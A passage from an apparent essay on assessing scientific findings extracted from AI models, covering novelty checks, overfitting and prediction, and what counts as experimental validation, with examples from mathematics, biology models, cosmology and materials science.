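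OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro also found one of the three rediscoveries, a counterexample for problem 397, in January 2026, and Harmonic's system Aristotle put the proof into a form that a computer could check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that the problem was later found to have been set in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The computer check had guaranteed that the proof was correct, but it couldn't show whether the result was original. It is also unclear how independent Aletheia's rediscoveries were. Feng and colleagues read its reasoning logs and saw no sign of copying, but they note that it could have absorbed the solutions during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

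The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to Scientific American, the wiki showed that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Feng and colleagues report that people announced AI-assisted solutions to three others, numbers 281, 333 and 1026, as new, then discovered that the literature had made those solutions redundant. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that a problem unsolved for fifty years may never have received serious attention.

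Feng and colleagues note that work by human mathematicians rarely turns out to be redundant in this way. They suggest that the AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention if a person had produced them. They find it highly plausible that people had already discovered all the solutions without known precedents, but never published them because they seemed too unimportant.

The same doubt doesn't apply to every AI result on the list. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and were solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But they describe numbers 90, 146 and 183 as famous problems on which mathematicians had published numerous papers and partial results. Number 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be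 exactly one unit apart. Many specialists would have known if someone had already settled it.

Specialists' attention to a famous problem works like a search that has been running for decades, so $m$ is small for a famous problem and large for an obscure one. An unnamed feature in a model of proteins or cells is closer to the obscure case, because nobody has posed a question about it, so no community has been watching for an answer.

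Adamczewski and Bloom add that novelty is a matter of degree even when a solution has no precedent. Solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way, and a small change to a known method may solve a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a network that generates crystal structures to meet a requested property. To demonstrate it, they asked for a material with a given resistance to compression, and collaborators synthesised one of the suggestions, a tantalum chromium oxide with the formula TaCr₂O₆. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it matched a compound that was reported in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training set. The match was hard to spot partly because MatterGen assigns tantalum and chromium to definite positions, whereas in the real material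 the two metals are mixed at random over the same positions. A search for the ordered structure can therefore miss a record of the disordered one. Features extracted from a model are hard to search for in a similar way, since earlier researchers wouldn't have recorded the same fact as a list of genes or a direction in activation space.

### Can software check for precedents?

Checking novelty by hand takes experts a long time, so systems that generate research ideas usually include an automated check. Liu and Zhai tested ten such systems and metrics by changing the set of prior papers and checking whether the novelty scores moved in the right direction. Metrics that compare the overall meaning of papers almost always detected when the set contained a copy or paraphrase of the paper under test. They did much worse when the researchers scattered a quarter of a paper's claims among several earlier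 papers. One metric correctly lowered its score for only 66% of papers, and another for 53%. The scattered claims resemble Swanson's situation, where the pieces of a finding are in print but no single document contains them all.

Agreement with human reviewers isn't a safe way to validate these tools. One system's scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related papers it was meant to compare against with those for a randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Evidently the system was judging the title and abstract, and this was enough to produce the correlation because reviewers' novelty ratings were closely tied to their view of a paper's quality.

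*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ClaimNov, which checks a proposal's novelty claim by claim. A language model first breaks the proposal into a few claims and sorts them by type, such as method or result. The system then retrieves the most similar claims of the same type from earlier papers, and the language model rates on a five-point scale how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. Finally, a stronger language model reads all the matches and decides whether the proposal as a whole is new.

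To test ClaimNov, the team rewrote 95 recent machine-learning papers as 380 research proposals, at four levels of disguise, and put the original papers in the pool of prior work. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the proposals and named the right source for 366. The team also tested whether it would wrongly reject ideas that were new relative to its pool, using 400 ideas that a language model had generated and that matched contributions researchers later published. ClaimNov rejected 1.5% of them. Some existing checkers did very well on the first test but poorly on the second. One rejected all 380 disguised papers, but it still rejected 359 after the team removed the originals from the pool, and it rejected 96% of the later-published ideas. The best existing checker, CoI-Agent, did about as well as ClaimNov on whole proposals.

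ClaimNov had a clearer advantage on proposals that were only partly old. When the team inserted one published contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov kept 91 of the ideas and CoI-Agent kept 76. That advantage helps in deciding whether a project is worth pursuing, but an extracted finding usually consists of a single claim, and the researcher needs to know whether that claim has a precedent. ClaimNov was much weaker at finding precedents, ranking the source of the inserted contribution first in only 25 of the 100 cases, while a standard keyword search did so in 74. Another test used 160 proposals, each with an earlier paper that a conference reviewer had cited against a particular contribution, and ClaimNov ranked that paper first for 21% of them.

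The test also supplied the prior literature, all from AI research, in pools of 20 papers for the disguised proposals and up to 400 for the others. If 40% of candidates are new, the earlier calculation with ClaimNov's rates gives a candidate that passes about a 95% chance of being new. This assumes that the pool already contains the precedent for any candidate that isn't new. If a researcher's own search finds the right paper only half the time, the chance drops to about 56%.

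### Gaps in databases and new biology

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to compile large catalogues of features inside biology models, and they usually decide which features represent known biology by comparing them with databases. In InterPLM, first released in 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University applied the technique to ESM-2, a network that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 features corresponded strongly to known concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer.

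Simon and Zou also used the features to find annotations missing from Swiss-Prot. One feature responds to the Nudix box, a short sequence pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot didn't list as having this pattern. The pattern was there, and another database, InterPro, had already recorded it.

If no database had recorded the motif in this protein, the result would have been a new fact about that protein, if confirmed, but biologists would already have known what a Nudix box is and does. New biology would require, for example, a motif that no database describes and evidence that it matters to what the protein does. InterPLM also reports coherent features that match no existing annotation, and these are better candidates for new biology. But the lack of a match shows only that Swiss-Prot has no corresponding category. It is little evidence that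 the pattern is absent from InterPro or the wider literature, and even less that it has a function.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) produced even larger catalogues for Geneformer and scGPT. Each network learned from the gene activity of at least 30 million individual human cells. Kendiukhov trained a separate autoencoder on every layer and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. To label each feature, he took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with gene sets in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. At least one label was found for 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's.

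Kendiukhov calls 99.8% of the Geneformer features "novel", meaning that a simpler method didn't find them, not that they are new to science. For each layer, he also ran a singular value decomposition and kept its 50 main directions. A feature counts as novel if its cosine similarity is no higher than 0.7 with any of them. More than half of these novel features match known biology in the databases, and they account for nearly all the known biology in the catalogue. Novelty scores for chess concepts also depend on the researchers' choice of comparison, in that case a set of human games.

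The 99.8% is partly due to arithmetic. If features were exactly at right angles, one direction could have a cosine above 0.7 with at most two of them, because the squared cosines can't add up to more than 1. Fifty directions could then match at most 100 of a layer's 4,608 features, so at least about 98% would count as novel whatever they represented. Real features are only roughly at right angles, so the limit is approximate, but a very high percentage was almost inevitable.

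The total of 82,525 may also count some biological concepts more than once. It sums the features from 18 layers, and Kendiukhov treats them as distinct concepts because their directions rarely match across layers. But two layers could represent the same process, such as cell division, in different directions.

### Does a feature describe how genes are regulated?

Many biologists hope that these networks have learned which genes control which others. A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes on or off, and a new link between a transcription factor and a target gene would be a valuable discovery. But two genes can be active together without one controlling the other. If both are needed for cell division, for example, their activity will rise and fall together.

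Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features reflect gene regulation, using data from an experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-targeting technique, to turn down one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. Of the 100 genes he chose, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But the features that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (about 6%), far short of the 30% he had set as the criterion for success. So Geneformer's features change when a cell's state changes, but they seldom indicate which genes a transcription factor controls.

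He then retrained the autoencoder on a mixture of immune, kidney, lung and leukaemia cells, in case the first one had done poorly because it was trained only on leukaemia cells. The number of transcription factors that passed rose from three to five, but none of the original three passed again, so even the few successes may be due to chance. The test could also miss new findings, because TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links and a feature that tracked an unrecorded one would count as a failure.

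*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), an earlier companion study by Kendiukhov, avoids this limitation by predicting the outcome of the experiments directly. Kendiukhov examined attention, the mechanism by which these networks weigh each gene against the others. Researchers often read a high attention score between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. He tested whether the scores could predict which genes would change when an experimenter turned down one gene. He measured success as the chance that a method ranks a gene that did change above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

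Geneformer's attention scored 0.70, and so did a simple correlation between the two genes' activity. Three baselines that used no network scored between 0.81 and 0.88. The best of them ranked genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell, so it gave the same ranking whichever gene the experimenter had turned down. Kendiukhov combined the three baselines into a single predictor that scored 0.895, and adding attention changed this score by less than 0.001. He also disabled the 50 parts of the attention mechanism that best matched known regulatory links, but this made no significant difference to the predictions.

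The comparison with correlation varied between cell types. In retinal cells, attention beat correlation (0.75 against 0.66), but variability alone did better than both, at 0.87. Predicting which genes change also differs somewhat from identifying direct regulation, because turning down one gene indirectly changes many others. Even so, someone who infers a new regulatory link from Geneformer's attention is relying on scores that add nothing to basic statistics about each gene. An unfamiliar link in these scores is more likely to reflect shared activity than unknown regulation.

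### Features without names

Nearly half of Geneformer's features and more than two thirds of scGPT's have no label. Undiscovered biology is only one possible explanation. An unlabeled feature may also reflect measurement noise or an artifact of the autoencoder. It may combine several known processes, so that its top 20 genes don't match any one of them well enough. Or it may represent a well-known process that is missing from the five databases.

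Kendiukhov examined the unlabelled features in four Geneformer layers. Only 2–3% of them formed clusters with similar genes, and the clusters he describes include the proteins of the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, which biologists have studied for decades. He also found that at least 95% of the unlabelled features tend to be active alongside labelled ones. However, he points out that each layer has only 6 to 12 groups of co-active features, which together cover almost all features, so nearly any feature would end up in a group with labelled ones. He concludes that most unlabelled features are probably not random noise, but that this falls well short of showing that they are biologically meaningful.

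Human experts face the same difficulty. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, gave an immunologist randomly chosen features from two cell models, scGPT and scVI, along with the genes that most influenced each feature. They also ran an automated comparison with known pathways. Each approach failed to interpret nearly half of the features. The researchers suggest that gaps in biological knowledge may explain some of these failures, but the experiment could not distinguish such cases from features that mean nothing. When they trained autoencoders on two collections of immune cells, only some features appeared in both, and a feature that doesn't reappear in similar data is a poor candidate for a discovery.

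An unlabelled feature consists of a direction in a network's activations and a list of inputs that make it active, so nobody can search the literature for it or test it. Before it can be a finding, somebody has to turn it into a claim about the world, for instance that a certain group of genes responds together to a lack of oxygen. Researchers can then check whether that claim is new and whether it is true.

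Researchers increasingly use language models to describe features, because nobody can read tens of thousands of gene lists. In InterPLM, Simon and Zou gave a language model examples of proteins on which a feature was more or less active, together with the proteins' database entries, and asked it to describe the pattern. They then checked whether the description could predict the feature's activity on other proteins. This tests whether the description fits the feature, but even if it fits well, the pattern it describes may already be in textbooks.

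A language model is trained on the literature, so its labels introduce published knowledge into the interpretation. This can hide a real discovery, because the model may label an unfamiliar pattern with the nearest familiar term. It can also create a false discovery if the model's interpretation reproduces an obscure published link between several genes on the list. The researcher may then credit the link to the cell network when it came from a paper in the language model's training data.

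Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, offer some evidence that interpretability tools depend on stored material in this way, though they worked with a language model rather than a biology model. Their agent looks up similar activations in a stored collection, along with the text that produced them, and doesn't train an autoencoder. It identified the main concepts in a passage better than a sparse autoencoder whose features another language model had labelled. They infer that current trained tools don't extract insights beyond what one could retrieve from their training data. A tool like their agent can't recognise a subject that its collection hardly covers, and the agent did poorly on summaries of US legislation until they added some legal documents, after which it did well.

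Researchers who use a language model to label features could run a simple control by having it label random sets of genes too. If those labels are as specific and plausible as the labels for the real features, then the latter are weak evidence that the scientific model has learned anything, whether new or already known.

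## Does the finding predict anything beyond the training data?

A claim may be missing from the literature because it is false. The data that suggested the claim are weak evidence for it, since the researcher chose it because it fitted those data. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives the extreme example of a look-up table that stores every recorded input with its output. The table fits the records perfectly but can't predict the output for any other input.

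A short formula can have nearly the same fault. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a rule for the wavelengths, in nanometres, of the four hydrogen lines he knew about:

$$\lambda_n = 364.56\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

A cubic polynomial in $n$ has four adjustable coefficients, so it can pass exactly through the same four points. But it predicts a fifth line at about 325 nanometres, while Balmer's formula predicts one at 397.0. Balmer knew of no fifth line, but the physicist Eduard Hagenbach told him that astronomers had already measured several more lines, and they were close to where Balmer's formula predicted.

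A search through a large network's features is likely to turn up some findings by chance. Suppose a researcher tests all 4,608 autoencoder features in one layer of Geneformer, the single-cell model, for a link with some disease, and none is actually linked. If the test has a 1% false-positive rate, about 46 features will appear to be linked, and some of those links will probably seem biologically plausible. If the researcher then tests those 46 on new patients, fewer than one should pass again by chance, on average.

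### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science call building a theory to fit existing evidence "accommodation", and they have long argued about whether prediction is worth more. Karl Popper held in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that evidence counts in a theory's favour only if it comes from a risky test, one that the theory could have failed. His favourite example was the eclipse expedition of 1919, which could have refuted Einstein's theory by finding that the Sun bent starlight by a different amount than the theory predicted. In 1970, Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. He called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict novel facts and some of these turn out to be true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit results that others have found.

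Popper and Lakatos at first tied novelty largely to timing, which can wrongly discount good evidence. Le Verrier had shown by 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newtonian theory allows, so the extra motion was already known when Einstein derived it in 1915. Physicists still rightly took it as strong support for his theory, because he had not adjusted any constant to obtain it. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist designed the theory to solve. John Worrall turned this into a rule about how scientists use results. If they use a result to set a theory's adjustable constant, it can help them choose between versions of the theory, but it doesn't support the general idea behind those versions. Balmer's fifth line passes Worrall's test, although astronomers had measured it before Balmer wrote his formula.

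The strongest objection is that none of this history should matter. A theory implies the same things no matter who invented it or when, and its support should depend only on what it says and what the evidence is. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". Carl Hempel made the point with Balmer's formula in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). If Balmer had known all the lines from the start and found the same formula, it would be just as simple and fit just as many lines, so it is hard to see why it should deserve less confidence.

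Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered a way to reconcile these views in 2004. They imagine two scientists. Penny fits a theory to part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie fits hers to all of the data. Annie may have overfitted, meaning that her theory follows the random errors in the data as well as the real pattern and so will predict badly. Penny could have overfitted too, but then she would probably have got the rest of the data wrong, so her success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

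Keynes and Hempel are right about cases where one can check for overfitting directly. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict from

$$\log L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data and $k$ is the number of adjustable constants. If we know that Annie used this score to balance fit against simplicity, it matters much less that she accommodated the data. Balmer's formula does well on any such measure because it has so little to adjust.

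For an extracted finding, however, it is usually impossible to count what the researchers could have adjusted. The symbolic regression that recovered Newton's law for Lemos and colleagues tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the formula it selected contains only one constant besides the masses. Researchers also choose which layer to inspect, which features to follow up and when to stop. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, point out that standard methods choose formulas by heuristics with no guarantee of performance, and recommend a probabilistic approach that considers a set of plausible formulas. This would help with the formula search but would not account for the choices researchers made before it. Predicting new data tests the result of all these choices together, so prediction deserves extra weight here even if Keynes and Hempel are right in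 principle.

### Four kinds of predictive test

Predictive tests differ in how far they go from the original data, and each can catch errors that others miss.

| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data of the same kind | Overfitting and chance matches | Any bias that runs through the whole dataset |
| A new population or instrument | Patterns peculiar to one hospital, machine or simulation code | Biases that the old and new sources share |
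| A later period | Answers that leaked into the training data, and patterns that do not last | Faults in instruments that are still in use |
| A different phenomenon | Formulas that give the right numbers for the wrong reason | Errors that do not affect the new phenomenon |

Testing on held-out data takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest test to spoil. If a researcher splits a million cells at random, cells from the same patient will end up in both the training and test sets, and a model that has memorised that patient's peculiarities will seem to generalise. The split has to separate patients, or whatever else the researcher wants to generalise across. Even with a proper split, both sets reflect the same laboratory's methods, which is why the proposed Alzheimer's marker needed testing in an independent group of patients.

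A test on a different phenomenon is the most demanding. Newton's law of gravitation, which he developed for the Moon and planets, also explained the tides. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits accurately but did badly when they fine-tuned it to predict forces. A failure on this test is harder to interpret than a failure on held-out data, because a finding can be true within a narrower range than its discoverers hoped. The four tests don't form a strict ranking, because a finding could hold up for ten years on the same faulty instrument and fail on the first new one.

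### A formula for dark matter

One of the best-known formulas that researchers have extracted from a network comes from Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos, where galaxies form. The team took one simulated universe containing 215,854 halos and tried to predict how crowded the surroundings of each one are. The measure was the overdensity

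$$\delta = \frac{\rho - \langle\rho\rangle}{\langle\rho\rangle}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of matter around the halo and $\langle\rho\rangle$ is the average density. An overdensity of 1 means twice the average.

They used a graph network, as Lemos and colleagues later did for the solar system, but connected only halos within roughly 150 million light years of each other. For each connection, one small neural network outputs a message of 100 numbers. A second small network predicts $\delta$ from the sum of the messages arriving at a halo and the halo's own properties. During training, a penalty on the size of the messages pushed the network to use as few of the 100 numbers as possible. By the end of training, only one of them varied noticeably, so each neighbour contributed a single number to the sum.

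The team then ran symbolic regression on the two small networks separately. This makes the search far easier. With a billion candidate formulas for each part, a joint search would have to cover $10^{18}$ combinations. For each part they chose a formula that balanced accuracy against complexity, then joined the two and fitted the constants again to the simulation data. The result was

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,\lvert\mathbf r_i - \mathbf r_j\rvert)^{C_7}}$$

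where $M_i$ is the mass of halo $i$, $\mathbf r_i$ is its position and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.0882. A formula that the researchers designed by hand, based on the total mass of halos within 20 distance units, had an error of 0.121.

Cranmer and colleagues describe the formula's form as new and say it makes physical sense that nearer halos count for more. The fitted constants suggest that the extracted formula resembles the hand-designed one, with a slightly more gradual cutoff. The exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, which makes a neighbour's influence almost constant up to a certain distance and close to zero beyond it. A neighbour 10% closer than the distance at which its weight falls to half still has 89% of its full weight, while one 10% farther away has only 13%. The formulas differ more in how they treat the halo's own mass. For the same neighbours, the hand-designed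 formula predicts a higher overdensity for a heavier halo, and the extracted formula predicts a lower one. The team left the detailed interpretation to a later astrophysics study.

To test whether the formula works outside its training range, the researchers removed the halos with an overdensity above 1, about 20% of the total, and repeated the procedure on the rest. They obtained a formula of the same form with nearly the same constants. The table gives the average errors.

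| | Halos used in training ($\delta \le 1$) | Withheld halos ($\delta > 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate inside the training range, but outside it the network's error more than doubled while the formula's rose by only 10%. This is good evidence that the formula was not overfitted, and stronger than a random split would have given, because the withheld halos were in denser surroundings than any the network had trained on. It also shows that a simplified copy can predict better than the original outside that range. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, explain that a formula may extrapolate well if it captures even an approximation of the underlying physics, but can fail dramatically if it doesn't. They add that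 some formulas fit the data but have no physical meaning.

However, all the halos came from one simulation at one moment, so the test could not have caught a peculiarity of that simulation. Cranmer and colleagues also ran the test after they had extracted the formula from the full set of halos, including the dense ones. The second extraction did not use the withheld halos, but they already knew the first result. They also do not report the hand-designed formula's error on the withheld halos, and that formula might have extrapolated just as well.

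### What cosmologists did next

Cosmologists seem to have adopted the method more than the formula, which has had little independent testing. In *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_m$ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) used the same approach to estimate $\Omega_m$, matter's share of the universe's energy density. They trained a small graph network on the positions and speeds of halos in simulations with different values of $\Omega_m$, holding out whole simulations for testing. They then extracted equations for the network's parts and simplified some of them by hand. On the test simulations, the average error was about 6.4% for the network and about 6.7% for the equations.

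All of these simulations used the same computer code, Gadget. The equations were about as accurate on halos from five other codes that calculate gravity by different numerical methods, so they are unlikely to reflect a quirk of Gadget. Neither of these studies tested Cranmer's dark-matter formula in a comparable way.

Shao and colleagues next tried galaxies, which are harder because gas, stars and black holes affect where galaxies form. The network and the equations both failed. The team then adjusted one constant, which sets the scale for speeds in the equations. They chose its value separately for each of six sets of simulations, using the true values of $\Omega_m$. The chosen values ranged from about 100 to 147 kilometres per second, and the equations' average errors fell to between 4% and 16%.

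By Worrall's rule, the results used to set the constant can't also count fully as successful predictions. They still give the equations some support where $\Omega_m$ varies across a thousand simulations, because a single constant couldn't produce accurate answers for all of them unless the equations had roughly the right form. But the lowest error, 4%, came from a set in which every simulation had the same $\Omega_m$, and there one adjustable constant can account for much of the accuracy. The comparison with the network is also uneven, since the team describes this adjustment only for the equations. In the real universe, nobody can tune the constant against the true value of $\Omega_m$, because that is the quantity they want to find. Shao and colleagues leave the question of how to set it for future work.

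### A test on later research

*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), by Vahe Tshitoyan, John Dagdelen and colleagues, is an example of the time-limited evaluation that King describes. They trained a simple network on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, to predict which words appear near each other. Training gives each word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding, and words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The researchers looked for materials whose embeddings were close to that of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. Some of the closest materials had never appeared in an abstract alongside thermoelectric terms, and the researchers treated these as predictions.

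The test used separate networks, each trained on the abstracts available before one of 18 cut-off years between 2001 and 2018. Each network ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, and the test counted how many of its top 50 appeared in later abstracts on the subject. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to have studied one of these materials as a randomly chosen unstudied one. The ratio fell to three when the random materials were limited to those with a band gap, a basic electronic property that useful thermoelectrics tend to have. The top five from the network trained on abstracts from before 2009 included copper gallium telluride (CuGaTe₂), which researchers reported as a good thermoelectric in 2012.

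The cut-off dates applied to the networks but not to the team, who knew how the field had developed when they designed the method and chose to test it on thermoelectrics. The outcome they measured is also ambiguous, because a material counted as a success if researchers later studied it as a thermoelectric, whether or not it was a good one. The embeddings may partly have captured which materials chemists were likely to try next, for example because those materials resembled known thermoelectrics. That would be a real prediction of scientists' behaviour, but only indirect evidence about the materials. A stronger test would rank the candidates and then compare the ranking with their measured performance.

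### From a mechanism to a prediction

Anyone can get predictions from a formula or a ranked list of materials by applying it to new cases, but a researcher has to work out what a feature or circuit inside a network implies about the world. Hu and colleagues argue that this requires knowing what the component does. Showing that disabling it changes the network's output isn't enough, since several accounts of its role could explain the same change. They recommend stating the operation the component is supposed to perform, then deriving which quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay roughly the same. They also suggest retraining the network from a different random start and checking which parts of the mechanism persist. A mechanism described this precisely can yield predictions that separate rival explanations.

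The steep drop with distance in Cranmer's formula could reflect how matter gathers around halos, or it could reflect the size of the region around each halo over which the team averaged the overdensity. Someone could test this without the graph network by recalculating the overdensity in a new simulation with a larger region and fitting the constants again. The drop should move outwards if it reflects the size of the region, and stay roughly where it was if it reflects how matter gathers.

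Such a test is only as good as the rules for judging it. If the drop moved by half the expected amount, a researcher who had not decided in advance what would count could read the result either way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, turn this concern into a scoring scheme for AI agents that analyse scientific data. Their benchmark contains 40 tasks based on published studies, with the original conclusions hidden. To earn full marks for generalising to new data, an agent must meet four conditions:

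- The validation data played no part in choosing the hypothesis, features, thresholds or model.
- The agent actually ran the planned analysis on new data.
- It fixed its measures, its thresholds and its rules for revising the conclusion before seeing the new results.
- It did not feed decisive observations from the validation data back into the search.

The four agents that Yang and colleagues tested earned between 0% and 0.41% of the available points for generalisation, compared with 83–87% for novelty. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because certain tasks supplied only one block of data and an agent that works in a single session can't easily prove that it fixed its criteria beforehand. But Yang and colleagues note that the agents rarely set data aside even when the task allowed it. All four agents ran on the same mid-capability model with its reasoning mode switched off, so the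 scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The scoring scheme gives generalisation only 10 of its 100 points, so a claim could in principle score 90 without any test on independent data. That seems too generous for findings from a search through thousands of features.

The rule against feeding results back is probably the easiest to break by accident. If a researcher tries a formula on a new simulation, sees it fail and adjusts an exponent, that simulation has become training data, and the researcher needs another simulation to test the revised formula.

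## Has an experiment confirmed the finding?

A pattern can hold up in new data without showing what causes what. A falling barometer predicts rain year after year, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. To learn whether one thing causes another, researchers usually have to change the first and measure the second. Reports on scientific models often describe findings as "validated", but the word can refer to a calculation inside the model or to an experiment on living cells.

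### Four things called validation

Suppose a network that predicts where proteins attach to DNA suggests that protein A helps protein B attach nearby. Researchers could check this in four ways.

| Activity | What the researchers do | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the model | Delete A's site from the network's input, or switch off an internal feature | The network's prediction for B depends on A's site |
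| Reanalysing existing data | Compare recorded binding near A's sites and far from them | B binds more where A has a site nearby |
| Intervening in the physical system | Edit A's site out of the DNA of living cells | A's site contributes to B's binding in those cells |
| Independent replication | Repeat the experiment in another group's laboratory | The result does not depend on one group's materials or methods |

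An experiment on the model tests only a claim about the model. Let $f(x)$ be the binding that the network predicts for a DNA sequence $x$, $g(x)$ the binding that occurs in the cell, and $x'$ the same sequence without A's site. The experiment measures $f(x)-f(x')$, but the biological claim is about $g(x)-g(x')$. Training brings $f$ closer to $g$ on natural sequences, but $x'$ may be unlike any of them.

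The two differences can also diverge for a more ordinary reason. Retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, sometimes carry binding sites for several proteins. If B tends to bind well inside one family of retrotransposons, the network may use A's site as a sign that a sequence belongs to that family. Deleting A's site would then lower the predicted binding even if B actually bound just as well without it.

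*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) uses "validate" in the looser sense. The researchers inserted pairs of protein-binding sites into the input of networks that predict how accessible DNA is. For 67 of 138 pairs, the predicted effect of both sites together exceeded what their separate effects would suggest. To "validate the specificity" of these predictions, the researchers repeated the insertions with networks for 189 cell types. This is a sensible check on whether an effect is particular to some cell types' networks, but networks produced both the prediction and the check.

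An intervention may not test a finding if it measures the wrong quantity. *Transfer learning reveals sequence determinants of the quantitative response* describes networks that predict how DNA accessibility changes with the amount of a protein. The laboratory test instead measured how strongly a piece of DNA switches on a gene for a light-producing enzyme. The researchers therefore first compared the two measures on 19 unaltered pieces of DNA. Fifteen were significantly active, and among these the two measures' responses to the protein's level were correlated. Without this check, a failed test could have meant either that the finding was wrong or that the enzyme assay was unsuitable.

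### Does it matter if nobody understands the network?

The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can make justified discoveries with an opaque network. Anyone can look up such a network's weights, but nobody can explain in meaningful terms what rule they carry out. Other philosophers worry that this opacity undermines any claim based on the network. Duede agrees in cases where the output is itself the claim, as when a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis.

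Duede then applies Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) and how they show that it is true (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of evidence about benzene, so the dream's reliability doesn't matter. In Duede's view, a network can play the same role as the dream. Its accuracy gives scientists a reason to pursue a hypothesis, which they must then justify by means other than those that produced it.

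One of Duede's two examples is a theorem about knots that mathematicians found with a network's help and then proved. The other, about earthquakes, involved no experiment. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. It ranked a location that had an aftershock above one that didn't about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the existing theory. They then found that three known measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede thinks a theory revised along these lines is justified without the network, because it agrees with first principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

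In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a formula that had two fitted constants and used only the distance from the rupture and the average slip along it. Stress changes also shrink with distance, so good predictions don't show that the stress measures matter apart from distance. Geophysicists can't test this by setting off large earthquakes, but they can compare places at the same distance from a rupture where the stress measures differ.

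Duede's argument is right about hypotheses that someone later tests independently. Without that test, the main reason to believe the hypothesis is the network's accuracy, so the network's opacity matters again. Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a genuine discovery must be interpretable, because people otherwise can't check or trust it. That requirement seems right if the discovery is the model itself, but too strict for a hypothesis that people can state and test without the model.

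Opacity also makes it harder to choose which findings to test. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, warns that the patterns a network relies on may be spurious correlations that mislead scientists. This matters little if a test takes an afternoon, but a laboratory that can run only a few experiments a year needs good reasons for choosing them. Mengaldo says an account of what the network used should be accurate, reproducible and understandable before experts build hypotheses on it. He considers these requirements necessary but not sufficient, and still expects experimental evidence for the hypotheses.

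### Spacing rules for proteins on DNA

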